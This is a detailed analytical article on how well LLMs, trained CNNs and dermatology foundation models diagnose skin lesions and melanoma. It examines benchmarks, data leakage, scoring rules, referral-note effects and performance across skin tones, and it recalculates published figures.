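The CNN had a clear advantage because its training images came from the ISIC Archive, which also includes MILK10k. Lynch removed the 200 test lesions and every other picture of the same lesions or patients before training, so the network could not have memorized the answers. But it probably learned from other images taken at the same clinics, with the same equipment and similar patients, while the LLMs got no examples.

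This comparison is reasonable for a doctor at one of those clinics, since a trained network and an untrained chat model are the tools available. It is poor evidence about which would do better in a hospital that contributed nothing to the archive, where the CNN might lose much of its lead. Giving the LLMs labeled examples might also narrow the gap, since examples helped GPT-4o on HAM10000.

Another possible data leak would have helped the LLMs, which still performed badly. MILK10k has been public since 2025, so the LLMs' training data may have included some of the test images and their diagnoses.

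The result comes from one author's web post, which used one prompt and 200 lesions, and another prompt could have changed which mistakes the LLMs made. The CNN's results are easy to check because Lynch put the network online with the same 200 lesions, and it runs in a phone's browser. A small trained network probably can beat two leading LLMs on this kind of image, but the size of the gap is less certain.

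### Why training on the task helps

Inception v3 is an old design that was first trained only on everyday photographs. Its ability to classify skin lesions comes from recent fine-tuning, which adjusts its filters using pictures with known diagnoses.

In the usual method, the network gives each possible diagnosis a probability, and the training program calculates a penalty from the probability p of the correct one:

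penalty = −ln(p)

If the network gives a melanoma a 10% probability of being melanoma, the penalty is about 2.3. At 80%, it is about 0.2. The program calculates how a small change to each filter would alter the penalty, then adjusts all the filters slightly to lower it. After tens of thousands of images, the filters respond more strongly to details that separate the diagnoses, such as the irregular mesh of brown lines that a dermoscope can show in a melanoma, or the small white cysts typical of a seborrheic keratosis.

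Training a general-purpose LLM does much less to teach it these details. Dermoscopic images with confirmed diagnoses are presumably a tiny part of its enormous mixture of training text and pictures, though companies don't publish what the mixture contains. The model may well have learned from textbooks that an irregular mesh suggests melanoma and still fail to detect one in a picture.

Training on labeled examples also makes a network less likely to overuse one diagnosis. If a network called 75 of 200 lesions basal cell carcinoma when only 25 were, training would penalize at least 50 of those answers and make that diagnosis less likely. The network learns roughly how common each diagnosis is in its training set, which becomes a weakness if doctors use it on a different mix of patients.

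Training also produces scores that people can use to set a threshold. Suppose a lesion has a probability q of being cancer. Discharging the patient risks a missed cancer, with an expected harm of q times the harm of a miss. Keeping the patient risks an unnecessary biopsy, with an expected harm of (1 − q) times the harm of a false alarm. Discharge is the better choice only if

q < harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

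If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a patient should be sent home only when the chance of cancer is below 1/20, or 5%. Suppose a network scores a lesion as 60% nevus, 30% melanoma and 10% basal cell carcinoma. The most likely diagnosis is benign, but the chance of cancer is 40%, so the patient should not be sent home. A sensible threshold would therefore catch at least some of the 14 melanomas that the CNN labelled benign, although it might miss others.

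The calculation works only if the scores match how often lesions with those scores turn out to be cancer, which someone has to check in each new setting. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that 18 health service trusts in England already use DERM, a purpose-built system from Skin Analytics, in ordinary care to discharge patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist.

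### Trained image models and 652 physicians

In *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, Anriot, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested three trained image models, rather than chat models like GPT-6 Astra, on a broader mix of cases. One was a first-generation CNN. The other two were versions of PanDerm, a dermatology foundation model, which is a large network that developers first train on a broad collection of images and then adapt to particular tasks. One version used only images of the lesion, while the other also used clinical photographs and patient details.

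Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study whose 1,117 cases came from an online testing platform and deliberately included rare and atypical tumors. Each case had clinical and dermoscopic images and a patient history. The 652 physicians worked through sets of 100 cases, some of them more than once, and sorted each lesion into one of nine categories.

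| Reader or model | Accuracy across nine categories |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm with clinical photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| First-generation CNN | 56.7% |

The CNN did worse than every group of physicians, including those in their first year. So training on labeled skin images doesn't guarantee good results on harder cases, even though it was enough to beat two LLMs on MILK10k. No LLM was tested on these cases, so the study doesn't show where one would have ranked.

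The order changed when the question was only whether a lesion was benign or malignant. According to McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, image-only PanDerm had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, against 0.65 for the physicians, and correctly cleared 94% of benign lesions. Since balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, PanDerm's sensitivity must have been about

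2 × 0.82 − 0.94 = 0.70

PanDerm therefore missed roughly 3 in 10 malignant lesions. The physicians had higher sensitivity, and their sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1.30, so they must have correctly cleared fewer than about 60% of the benign lesions. The most experienced physicians caught the largest share of cancers. PanDerm's advantage, like GPT-4V's, was that it raised fewer false alarms. But PanDerm clears so many benign lesions that a clinic could accept more false alarms and lower the model's threshold to catch more cancers, if it can obtain the underlying scores.

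PanDerm performed worse when given extra information. Anriot and colleagues suggest this was because it was trained on close-up photographs but tested on more distant, cluttered ones. GPT-4V, however, improved when given a clinical photograph along with the dermoscopic image. These results are compatible because a model can use an extra picture only if it can interpret that kind of picture.

Many of the malignant lesions that both versions of PanDerm missed seemed to be on the palms, soles or nails. The researchers think public training sets may contain too few melanomas from those places, a gap that more training on the same images would not fix.

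At least two of the researchers, Yan and Tschandl, also co-wrote the paper that introduced PanDerm, with Yan as first author. Their interest in the model is less worrying because the study did not put PanDerm ahead of the experts on the main measure.

### An LLM with dermatology training

If labeled skin images help a CNN, they might also help an LLM. DermFlow is a commercial model built by further training Claude on dermatology data. *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) compares it with Claude Sonnet 4 and with clinicians on 68 pigmented lesions from 59 patients at clinics in Indiana. Pathologists had found 49 melanomas, 15 atypical lesions and 4 benign ones.

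The headline results strongly favor DermFlow.

| | DermFlow | Claude Sonnet 4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 93.9% | 81.6% | 67.3% |
| Specificity | 89.5% | 52.6% | 84.2% |
| Right category anywhere on the list | 92.6% | 73.5% | 72.1% |
| Right category for the first diagnosis | 47.1% | 8.8% | 38.2% |
| First diagnosis, averaged over the three categories | 41.8% | 34.7% | 57.6% |

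The sensitivity and specificity appear to use the generous rule, which counts an answer as right if any listed diagnosis falls into the correct category. DermFlow got 46 of 49 melanomas and 17 of 19 other lesions right, for a total of 63 of 68, which matches the 92.6% in the third row. The same calculation also matches the third-row figures for Claude and the clinicians.

As with top-3 accuracy, a model that gave the same list for every picture ("melanoma, atypical nevus, common nevus") would score 100% on both measures. A list with melanoma on it can count as correct for a benign mole, so DermFlow's specificity of 89.5% doesn't mean it cleared 89.5% of the lesions that weren't melanoma. Its lists included something atypical or malignant for 65 of the 68 lesions, which the researchers counted as a recommendation to biopsy. Biopsying nearly all of them may be right for such worrying lesions,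 but it is weak evidence that DermFlow can tell which moles to leave alone.

The first diagnosis is more informative. Always answering "melanoma" would have put 72.1% of these lesions in the right category, well above the score of any of the three. Averaging accuracy over the three categories removes the benefit of always giving the same answer, and the clinicians then score highest. Claude's average of 34.7% is about what guessing would get. But only 4 lesions were benign, so one mistake on them changes the average by more than 8 percentage points.

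The clinicians' 16 missed melanomas were wrong diagnoses written in the notes before a biopsy. The clinicians biopsied every lesion in the study, so these melanomas were still diagnosed. The comparison doesn't include lesions that clinicians decided not to biopsy, so it doesn't measure how often they were right to leave a mole alone or how often they missed a melanoma by doing so.

The comparison between DermFlow and Claude can't isolate the effect of dermatology training, because DermFlow received the patient's history as well as the image, while Claude received only the image. The two models also ran at different temperature settings. The researchers say in one part of the paper that the design isolates the effect of specialized training, and in another that it isolates the effect of the history, but the design mixes the two. Giving both models the same images, once with the history and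 once without, would separate these effects.

Some of DermFlow's advantage may come from how the researchers chose and prepared the images. They used DermFlow itself to decide which images were good enough to include. More than half showed surgical pen marks, and DermFlow's first diagnosis was right for 53.8% of the marked lesions and 37.9% of the unmarked ones. The group was small, so this difference could be due to chance.

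One of the four authors, N.J., disclosed having helped guide DermFlow's development, and also worked on the study's design, software and validation. The other three declared no commercial or financial conflicts. A disclosed interest doesn't make the results wrong, but the scoring rule, the extra patient information and the image selection could all have favored DermFlow.

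## Why is answering dermatology questions a different task?

To tell melanomas from benign lesions, a model has to interpret a picture. It can answer many dermatology questions without one, using text it learned in training or clues in the question. The same kind of model can therefore do well on one task and badly on the other. In April 2024, ChatGPT's answers to 23 of 25 questions about melanoma care agreed with American guidelines. Four months later, Perlmutter and colleagues showed GPT-4 pictures of 40 melanomas, and it missed 19.

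### Four tasks side by side

| Task | Input | Possible answers | Score from guessing | Who grades | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma or benign | One image and a fixed question | Two | 50% balanced accuracy | Researchers compare the answer with the known diagnosis | Calling a melanoma a mole |
| Question about melanoma care | Text only | Any text | Near zero, with no exact figure | A person compares the answer with a guideline | Leaving out a surgical option |
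| Exam question with a picture | An image, a question and often a patient history | Often four or five | 25% with four options, 20% with five | A program checks the answer key | Choosing a disease that looks similar |
| List of possible diagnoses | One or more photographs, sometimes with a doctor's note | Any skin disease | Depends on how common the most frequent diagnoses are | Dermatologists or another language model | Repeating a wrong suggestion from the note |

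An accuracy of 60% would be poor on the first task, fair on the third and very good on the fourth, so percentages from different tasks are not directly comparable.

When questions have no answer choices, it is easy to overlook how well a model could score by guessing. In *Large language models for dermatological image interpretation*, Cirkel, Lechner and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the most likely diagnosis in each of 500 photographs. The photographs showed only four conditions, and 254 showed psoriasis, so always answering "psoriasis" would have been right 50.8% of the time. Only three models beat that, and the best, GPT-4o, scored 67.8%.

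Even within that test, high accuracy on one disease didn't guarantee high accuracy on another. GPT-4o mini recognized 80.3% of the psoriasis pictures but only 12.9% of those showing erysipelas, a bacterial skin infection.

### Knowing about melanoma and recognizing one

The guideline result comes from *Alignment of ChatGPT Responses With AAD Guidelines for Cutaneous Melanoma* (2026). Two of the researchers asked ChatGPT the 25 questions that the American Academy of Dermatology had used to prepare its 2019 guidelines, then compared the answers with the Academy's recommendations and later research.

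The one clear disagreement was about surgery for melanoma in situ, which has not grown beyond the outer layer of the skin. ChatGPT left out key information about staged excision and Mohs surgery, in which surgeons check the edges of the removed tissue under a microscope before closing the wound. The guidelines made no recommendation on one pathology question because there was too little evidence. ChatGPT therefore probably agreed with the Academy on 23 of the 24 questions where agreement was possible.

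The guidelines had been public for five years, so ChatGPT may have learned them in training. That wouldn't make its answers less useful to someone asking about treatment, but memorizing a guideline doesn't help a model recognize a mole that wasn't in its training data. Questions about treating melanoma also usually assume that a pathologist has made the diagnosis, so the hardest part of the classification task is already done.

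An early test of GPT-4V compared text and images more directly. Researchers gave the model a written case for each of nine common skin conditions, and 54 photographs that two dermatologists had chosen as typical examples of those conditions. GPT-4V named the right condition for 29 of the photographs (54%) and for 89% of the written cases, probably 8 of 9.

When the researchers gave GPT-4V both the photograph and the written case, it was again right 89% of the time, so adding the photograph brought no measurable benefit. One would expect this if the model relied mostly on the text, a bias the researchers also noticed. A written case can make the task much easier because a person has already decided which findings matter and described them.

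### 5,811 hospital consultations at Yale

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, tested how models handle photographs and notes from real patients. They collected 5,811 consultations, with 46,405 photographs, in which another doctor had asked Yale's hospital dermatology services for advice. They had the original referral notes for 2,351 of these. One note described an "itchy bumpy rash" on both arms and legs, which the dermatologist diagnosed as prurigo nodularis (hard, itchy bumps) or pruritus (itching).

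The team asked five models for the three most likely diagnoses and gave credit if any of them matched the dermatologist's, so a model could get credit even when its first answer was wrong. For comparison, they used three public collections of ordinary photographs: DermNet, Fitzpatrick17k, and SCIN, which contains pictures contributed by the public. They scored a sample of up to 2,000 cases from each source, using GPT-4o to judge whether the diagnoses matched.

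| Model | DermNet | Fitzpatrick17k | SCIN | Hospital images alone | Hospital images with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42.25% | 32.35% | 48.60% | 24.65% | 38.93% |
| MedGemma-4B | 26.55% | 20.00% | 39.50% | 13.35% | 28.75% |
| LLaVA-Med | 5.50% | 8.10% | 7.75% | 4.10% | 27.45% |
| InternVL | 7.70% | 4.15% | 20.25% | 8.25% | 21.45% |
| SkinGPT-4 | 2.55% | 3.10% | 11.05% | 1.50% | 6.10% |

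GPT-4.1 did worse on the hospital photographs than on any public collection, by 17.6 percentage points compared with DermNet and 7.7 compared with Fitzpatrick17k. The paper states that no model did better on the hospital cases than on the public collections, but InternVL did slightly better on them than on DermNet and about twice as well as on Fitzpatrick17k.

About 44% of the hospital cases were severe, compared with less than 20% in the public collections, and many of the difficult cases were drug reactions. The hospital photographs also had uneven lighting, distracting backgrounds and multiple lesions. The study therefore can't separate the effect of harder diseases from that of messier photographs.

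GPT-4.1's hospital scores may also be slightly too high. The team excluded cases where a model gave no response, and the published confidence intervals imply that it scored about 1,670 GPT-4.1 answers for the hospital images, compared with 2,000 for DermNet. If the missing cases were refusals, counting them as errors would lower the score for images alone from 24.65% to about 20.5%. However, the grading may have made scores too low. In a check on hospital cases, GPT-4o accepted only about 81% of the answers that dermatologists had accepted, although the dermatologists could also credit diagnoses after the first three.

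These figures don't estimate how often GPT-4.1 would recognize a melanoma. The paper doesn't report melanoma separately, and the reference answer was a dermatologist's conclusion, whether or not a biopsy had confirmed it.

The models are also old. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and OpenAI has released several generations since. The other four are open models, some from 2023 or 2024, and the largest is built on a language model with 13 billion parameters. Current models might do considerably better on the same consultations. The study is therefore better evidence that results can change between public and hospital images than it is evidence of what the best models can do now.

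### What the referring doctor's note adds

Some referral notes only described the patient, while others, which the team called "leading", suggested a diagnosis. The team reported results for each kind separately and measured how often a note turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. The next table converts GPT-4.1's results into shares of all cases.

| Type of note | Correct from images alone | Wrong answers the note corrected | Right answers lost with the note | Correct with the note |
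|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggested diagnosis | 23.5% | 16.4% | 7.7% | 32.2% |
| Suggested diagnosis | 23.1% | 28.8% | 5.3% | 46.6% |

Notes that suggested a diagnosis raised accuracy by 23.5 points, compared with 8.7 for other notes. GPT-4.1 may have combined the suggestion with evidence from the images, or it may simply have repeated the suggestion. The study did not test the models on the notes alone, which would have helped distinguish these explanations. LLaVA-Med's results suggest that copying can explain much of the improvement. It was right in only 4.1% of cases from the images alone but in 27.45% with the notes, so most of its correct answers depended on the text.

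The paper plausibly warns that misleading notes can cause errors, but its comparison doesn't test this directly, because the "leading" group includes both right and wrong suggestions. GPT-4.1 changed fewer right answers to wrong ones when the note suggested a diagnosis than when it didn't. Some of these changes could also be ordinary variation, since a model may answer the same question differently the second time. Running the images alone again would show how many right answers become wrong without any note.

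Jiang and colleagues write that adding context worsened SkinGPT-4's performance in as many as 84% of cases. That percentage matches the published totals only if it refers to cases the model had got right from the image alone. There were very few of these, and the confidence interval fits 16 of 19 correct answers becoming wrong. Those 16 would be under 2% of all the cases with non-leading notes.

The team also tested whether the models could identify urgent cases. It had GPT-4o check whether the models' diagnoses resembled any on a list of severe conditions, rather than asking the models about urgency. With the notes, GPT-4.1 had a sensitivity of 59.1% and a specificity of 59.5%, which gives a Youden index of 0.19. LLaVA-Med had a higher sensitivity, 64.5%, but a specificity of 49.2%, for an index of 0.14. These results are not much better than guessing, although the paper suggests that such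 models might be useful for screening.

This urgency test is even less informative about how well a model assesses suspicious moles. The only melanomas on its list of severe conditions were nodular or ulcerating. Many early melanomas are neither, so a model could miss them without its score changing much.

### Reading the picture or reasoning about it

Dermatologists also rated a small sample of answers from the four open models, but none from GPT-4.1. They scored the answers from 1 to 5 on following the instructions, factual accuracy, and "specificity," meaning how well the answer emphasized features relevant to the correct diagnosis. This is unrelated to the specificity that measures false alarms.

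On hospital images, MedGemma's correct answers averaged 4.25 for this kind of specificity, and its wrong answers averaged 1.23. The gap in factual accuracy was smaller, with averages of 4.50 for correct answers and 3.36 for wrong ones. The team concluded that most failures came from missing or misreading important visual features rather than from faulty reasoning.

The ratings only weakly support that conclusion. The percentages are consistent with only 30 answers per model in each setting, so the MedGemma comparison probably rests on 8 correct answers and 22 wrong ones. The dermatologists also knew the correct diagnosis. If a model mistook psoriasis for eczema and described eczema perfectly, it would probably get a low specificity score for emphasizing features of the wrong disease. Wrong answers would then score badly whether the model had misread the picture or reasoned poorly.

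The prompt called only for three diagnoses, so a model was unlikely to describe the picture or explain its reasoning. In a better test, the model would first describe the lesion. Researchers would then correct any mistakes in the description and see whether the model reached the right diagnosis. If it did, the original error probably came from misreading the picture.

In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about MedGemma-4B. They tested its image encoder, MedSigLIP, without the language model. MedSigLIP converts pictures and disease names into lists of numbers, and the researchers chose the disease whose list was most similar to the picture's. This method needs no labeled examples from the test collection.

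The encoder alone was more accurate than the full model on all four collections where the two were compared, by an average of 10.26 percentage points. On clinical photographs from Derm7pt, the encoder was right 24.18% of the time and the full model 16.46%. The full model therefore seems to lose or fail to use useful information that its encoder has extracted. This supports the view that the models use pictures poorly, but it also suggests that a better encoder alone might not solve the problem.

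The same team then covered the main lesion in 200 images. MedGemma still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, usually basal cell carcinoma. When the researchers prompted it to describe the visible features before deciding, that figure fell to 28%. The new prompt also improved accuracy on ordinary images, so it didn't just make the model decline to diagnose more often.

### Right answers without the picture

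Larger models can also answer questions about pictures they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks, three of them medical, and tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini Pro without telling the models that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

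The researchers call this ratio the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The mirage score can be high even when the text contains no hidden clue, because it doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. Suppose a model is 65% accurate at telling melanoma from benign lesions on a test with equal numbers of each. Without the pictures, it could still get 50% by guessing, which would give a mirage score of 50/65, or 77%.

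Guessing explains only part of what the team found. They trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark after removing the pictures. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in the questions and answers that predicted the right choice, so a high score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

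*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined six collections of medical picture questions and identified several kinds of clue that could support a right answer without the intended finding, including the wording of the options, the patient's history, and text or marks on the image. The researchers caution that this doesn't mean models never use the pictures.

A simple melanoma test is less vulnerable to clues in the text than a dermatology exam. If the question is identical for every lesion and half the lesions are melanomas, the wording can't reveal which ones are melanomas. A model with no image would have an expected balanced accuracy of 50%, however much it knew about melanoma. A model that does reliably better must be using the image, although it could be relying on a pen mark or the patient's wrinkles instead of the lesion. A balanced accuracy of 65% may be modest, but it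 is easier to interpret than a high score on an exam whose text reveals some of the answers.

Adding the patient's age or a doctor's note makes the test more like ordinary practice but weakens this protection. Researchers can check how much the added text helps by running the same cases without the image.

Missing pictures can also cause false alarms. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose a skin photograph that they had not attached. Some responses mentioned the missing photograph or gave no diagnosis, but melanoma was among the most common answers. Someone whose upload failed without warning could get a convincing description of a melanoma that did not exist.

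### Tests that grade more than the diagnosis

Three newer benchmarks are designed to measure more of what a dermatologist does. *DermoGPT* (Ru, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the one with the most questions, DermoBench, which has 33,999 across 11 tasks. In some tasks, the model must identify features of a lesion or describe it. In others, it must give a diagnosis, sometimes in steps from a broad group to a specific disease, or explain the reasoning behind one. The last task compares accuracy across skin types.

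DermoBench shows how much the number of options matters. Its makers gave the same models diagnosis questions with 4 options and with 25. Guessing would earn 25% on the first kind and 4% on the second, so a fair comparison should adjust for chance:

adjusted score = (accuracy − guessing score) / (1 − guessing score)

An adjusted score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model or reader | 4 options | 25 options | Adjusted, 4 options | Adjusted, 25 options |
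|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.50% | 34.75% | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.35% | 34.15% | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.60% | 47.20% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Dermatologists | 85.00% | 77.00% | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The models' scores fell much more than the dermatologists' when the list grew, even after this adjustment. A short list probably helps a model by leaving out diseases it would otherwise confuse with the right one. Llama 3.2 90B was an exception, scoring 47.85% with 4 options and 51.65% with 25. More options should not make a question easier, so something about the format may have affected its answers.

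One task in the benchmark is more relevant to melanoma than most because it asks about features in dermoscopic images, of the kind doctors use in a seven-point checklist for melanoma. Dermatologists scored 83.00%, GPT-4o mini 41.19% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 29.73%. The models' low scores suggest that a model's explanation of why a mole looks suspicious may be unreliable even when its final answer is right.

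A model that describes lesions better than another may still be worse at diagnosing them. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, scored 50.30 out of 100 for detailed descriptions, compared with 40.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemini did better on four-option diagnosis questions. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the descriptions against reference texts that dermatologists had revised. Dermatologists scored 73.36, so some lost points may reflect differences in wording or emphasis rather than mistakes.

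DermBench is a separate benchmark, despite its similar name. In *Towards Trustworthy Dermatology MLLMs*, Shen, Qian and colleagues (2025) paired 4,000 images from DermNet with diagnostic explanations that language models drafted and dermatologists corrected. The tested models wrote their own explanations, which a language model scored from 0 to 5 for accuracy, safety, medical grounding, coverage, reasoning and description.

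All nine models scored higher for description than for accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest safety score, 4.29, but scored only 2.60 for accuracy. An explanation can be cautious and well written but reach the wrong diagnosis, and averaging these scores would hide that error, which is the most important one. The judge compared each answer only with the reference text, without checking the image. It could therefore penalize a correct observation that the reference omitted, or miss an error that both texts shared.

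In *MedLesionVQA*, Yu, Wang and colleagues break visual diagnosis into seven abilities and include questions about a lesion's size, color, shape and boundary. Their 12,000 images come from real patient visits and were never public, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The dataset covers 96 diseases and 110 body regions, and medical experts checked its 19,000 questions and answers.

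The best of more than 20 models answered 56.2% of questions correctly, compared with 61.4% for primary physicians and 73.2% for senior specialists. The benchmark covers several steps of the examination, so these figures are not rates of correct diagnosis. A model could gain points for recognizing that a dark spot is on the back and has an uneven edge, then lose only one point for calling the melanoma a mole.

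## Do the results hold across skin tones, ages and sexes?

The evidence on skin tone conflicts. On one collection of ordinary photographs, ChatGPT and Gemini did much worse on cancers in dark skin than in lighter skin, but on dermoscopic images from MILK10k, GPT-5.2 detected a larger share of the cancers in darker skin. Neither collection has enough melanomas in dark skin to show how often a model would miss one. There is less evidence on age and sex, and the main study included only 24 images of melanoma in people under 40.

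### Why skin tone might matter

Skin cancer is less common in people with darker skin but often does them more harm, as Shah and Agarwal (2026) note in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*. A larger share of melanomas in darker skin occur on the palms, soles and nails, according to Frederickson and colleagues. Test collections can leave out melanomas at these sites. HAM10000, for example, has none from under the nails, so a high score on it doesn't show that a model can recognize them.

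Most test images also come from people with light skin. Researchers usually describe skin with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (always burns, never tans) to type VI (never burns, tans deeply). In *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing*, Benčević, Romić and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate skin type from dermoscopic images. It classified only 0.9% of the 33,126 images in ISIC's 2020 collection and 0.6% of the lesions in MILK10k as type V or VI.

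Smaller test sets also have few or no images of darker skin. The 200 PH2 images that Perlmutter and colleagues used include 12 of type IV skin and none of types V or VI. None of Boostani's patients had skin types IV to VI, and Cirone's letter used few images of darker skin.

### Five results from the same photographs

The Diverse Dermatology Images collection (DDI) is an exception. Its 656 photographs show biopsied lesions from Stanford clinics, and Bhagwat and colleagues used them to test ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two dermatologists sorted the patients into three skin-type groups, using records of in-person visits. From lightest to darkest skin, the groups have 49, 74 and 48 malignant lesions.

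At least four research groups have run multimodal LLMs on these photographs. The table shows their results by skin type.

| Model | Measure | Images per group | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Right diagnosis among three, all lesions | 208, 241, 207 | 16.8% | 29.5% | 15.9% |
| ChatGPT, earlier version | Sensitivity for cancer | About 48, 72, 46 | 47.9% | 65.3% | 28.3% |
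| GPT-4o | Sensitivity for cancer | 17, 17, 17 | 52.9% | 70.6% | 52.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | Average score on cancers, from 0 to 3 | 49, 74, 48 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average score on cancers, from 0 to 3 | 49, 74, 48 | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.65 |

Researchers obtained the figures in the second row by asking ChatGPT about each photograph, "Is this image concerning for malignancy?" The percentages fit 23 of 48 cancers in light skin, 47 of 72 in medium skin and 13 of 46 in dark skin, which suggests that the team left out five cancers for which ChatGPT gave no clear answer. The differences among the three groups are very unlikely to be chance (P = 0.0004), but much of the evidence for them comes from the good result in medium skin. The gap between light and dark skin alone is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19.

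The same test had specificities of 63.3%, 79.8% and 69.7% in the three groups. The researchers called these similar (P = 0.38). But with about 150 benign lesions in each group, differences that large would give a P value below 0.01, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

In an October 2023 test, GPT-4V listed the right diagnosis about as often for lesions in dark skin (33 of 207) as in light skin (35 of 208). The significant difference between skin tones arose because it did better in the middle group. The researchers described the result as a drop specific to dark skin, but the data do not show one. Accuracy was low in every group, partly because the prompt offered nearly 80 diagnoses.

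Shah and Agarwal found no gap between light and dark skin with GPT-4o, which caught 9 of 17 cancers in each. But the margin of error on 9 of 17 is about 24 percentage points either way, so the true detection rates could differ widely in either direction. The test included 51 cancers, above the minimum of 48 they had calculated, but that minimum was for the whole test, not for each skin type.

The strongest evidence of a gap comes from Bhagwat and colleagues. They gave a model 3 points for listing the right diagnosis first, 2 for listing it second, 1 for third, and 0 for leaving it out. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 2.1 on cancers in light and medium skin but 0.65 in dark skin, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Naming a different cancer earned no points, although it might still have led to a biopsy.

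These results are weaker evidence than five separate tests would be, because they all use some or all of the same 48 cancers in dark skin. If those cancers are unusual or hard to photograph, every model will do badly on them. "Cancer" here also includes basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, lymphomas and Kaposi sarcoma, so the 28.3% is not a sensitivity for melanoma. Bhagwat and colleagues suggest that future studies identify which diagnoses cause the gap.

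Older image classifiers also had trouble with this collection. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022) reports that both they and dermatologists did worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases. Fine-tuning the classifiers on DDI images closed the gap between light and dark skin, so the photographs of dark skin probably contain enough information for a diagnosis, which the classifiers had not learned to use. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* estimates that, across studies of skin-lesion AI, the AUC is 0.07 lower in darker skin.

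Adding example images to the prompt is easier than fine-tuning, but it can create new differences between groups. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) found that models learn from the examples how common a disease is in each group. If the examples of dark skin were mostly benign, a model might call lesions in dark skin benign too often. Performance still differed between groups after the team controlled for this effect.

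### GPT-5.2 did worse in lighter skin

Frederickson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 460 MILK10k lesions, 92 in each of five skin-tone classes. They concluded that its performance was broadly consistent across the classes, with no systematic decline in darker skin. The next table gives the results for dermoscopic images alone, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Skin-tone class | Cancers called malignant | Benign lesions called benign | Youden index |
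|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (darkest) | 30 of 38 (78.9%) | 28 of 54 (51.9%) | 0.31 |
| 2 | 40 of 48 (83.3%) | 21 of 44 (47.7%) | 0.31 |
| 3 | 19 of 48 (39.6%) | 30 of 44 (68.2%) | 0.08 |
| 4 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 20 of 44 (45.5%) | −0.17 |
| 5 (lightest) | 23 of 48 (47.9%) | 28 of 44 (63.6%) | 0.12 |

Performance did not decline in darker skin, but it was not consistent across skin tones either. GPT-5.2 caught 81% of the cancers in the two darkest skin-tone classes and 42% in the other three. This is partly because it called more lesions malignant in the darker classes (65% against 41%), but that doesn't explain the whole difference, since specificity was only 9 points lower there. In the three lighter classes combined, its Youden index was 0.01, which is no better than guessing.

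The researchers compared F1 scores and reported no statistically significant differences, which is hard to reconcile with their table. The F1 score was 0.72 in class 2 and 0.40 in class 4. That gap is roughly four standard errors and should remain significant even after correcting for ten comparisons.

It is unclear why GPT-5.2 did better in the darker classes. Those classes may have contained more of the cancers that are easier to recognize, but the table groups all cancers together. The study can't show that GPT-5.2 detects melanoma equally well in every skin tone. The darkest class had only 38 cancers of all kinds, and probably far fewer melanomas.

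This study's results may differ from those of the DDI tests because MILK10k's images were dermoscopic and DDI's were ordinary photographs. The two collections also define dark skin differently. The age of the model is unlikely to explain the difference, because ChatGPT 5.2 was among the models that did worse on dark skin in DDI.

### How dark is the darkest group?

ISIC labels skin tone in MILK10k from 0 (very dark) to 5 (very light), a scale it deliberately kept separate from the Fitzpatrick types. Only 6 lesions were in class 0, so Frederickson and colleagues merged it with class 1. The merged class had 111 lesions, but they excluded 19 because it was uncertain whether these were benign or malignant.

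If Benčević and colleagues are right that 0.6% of MILK10k's 5,240 lesions are in skin of types V and VI, the collection has only about 31 such lesions. Most of the 92 lesions in its darkest class would then come from people with type IV skin or lighter, whereas the darkest DDI group contains only types V and VI. GPT-5.2 could therefore perform well on the darkest MILK10k class and still perform poorly on very dark skin.

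The estimate of 31 may be too low. The network's skin-type ratings agreed only moderately with those of dermatologists who had seen the patients in person. Its ratings also tended to be too light for darker skin, on average by about half a type for type V and nearly a whole type for type VI. Its training images of known skin color came from a single center and showed no cancers.

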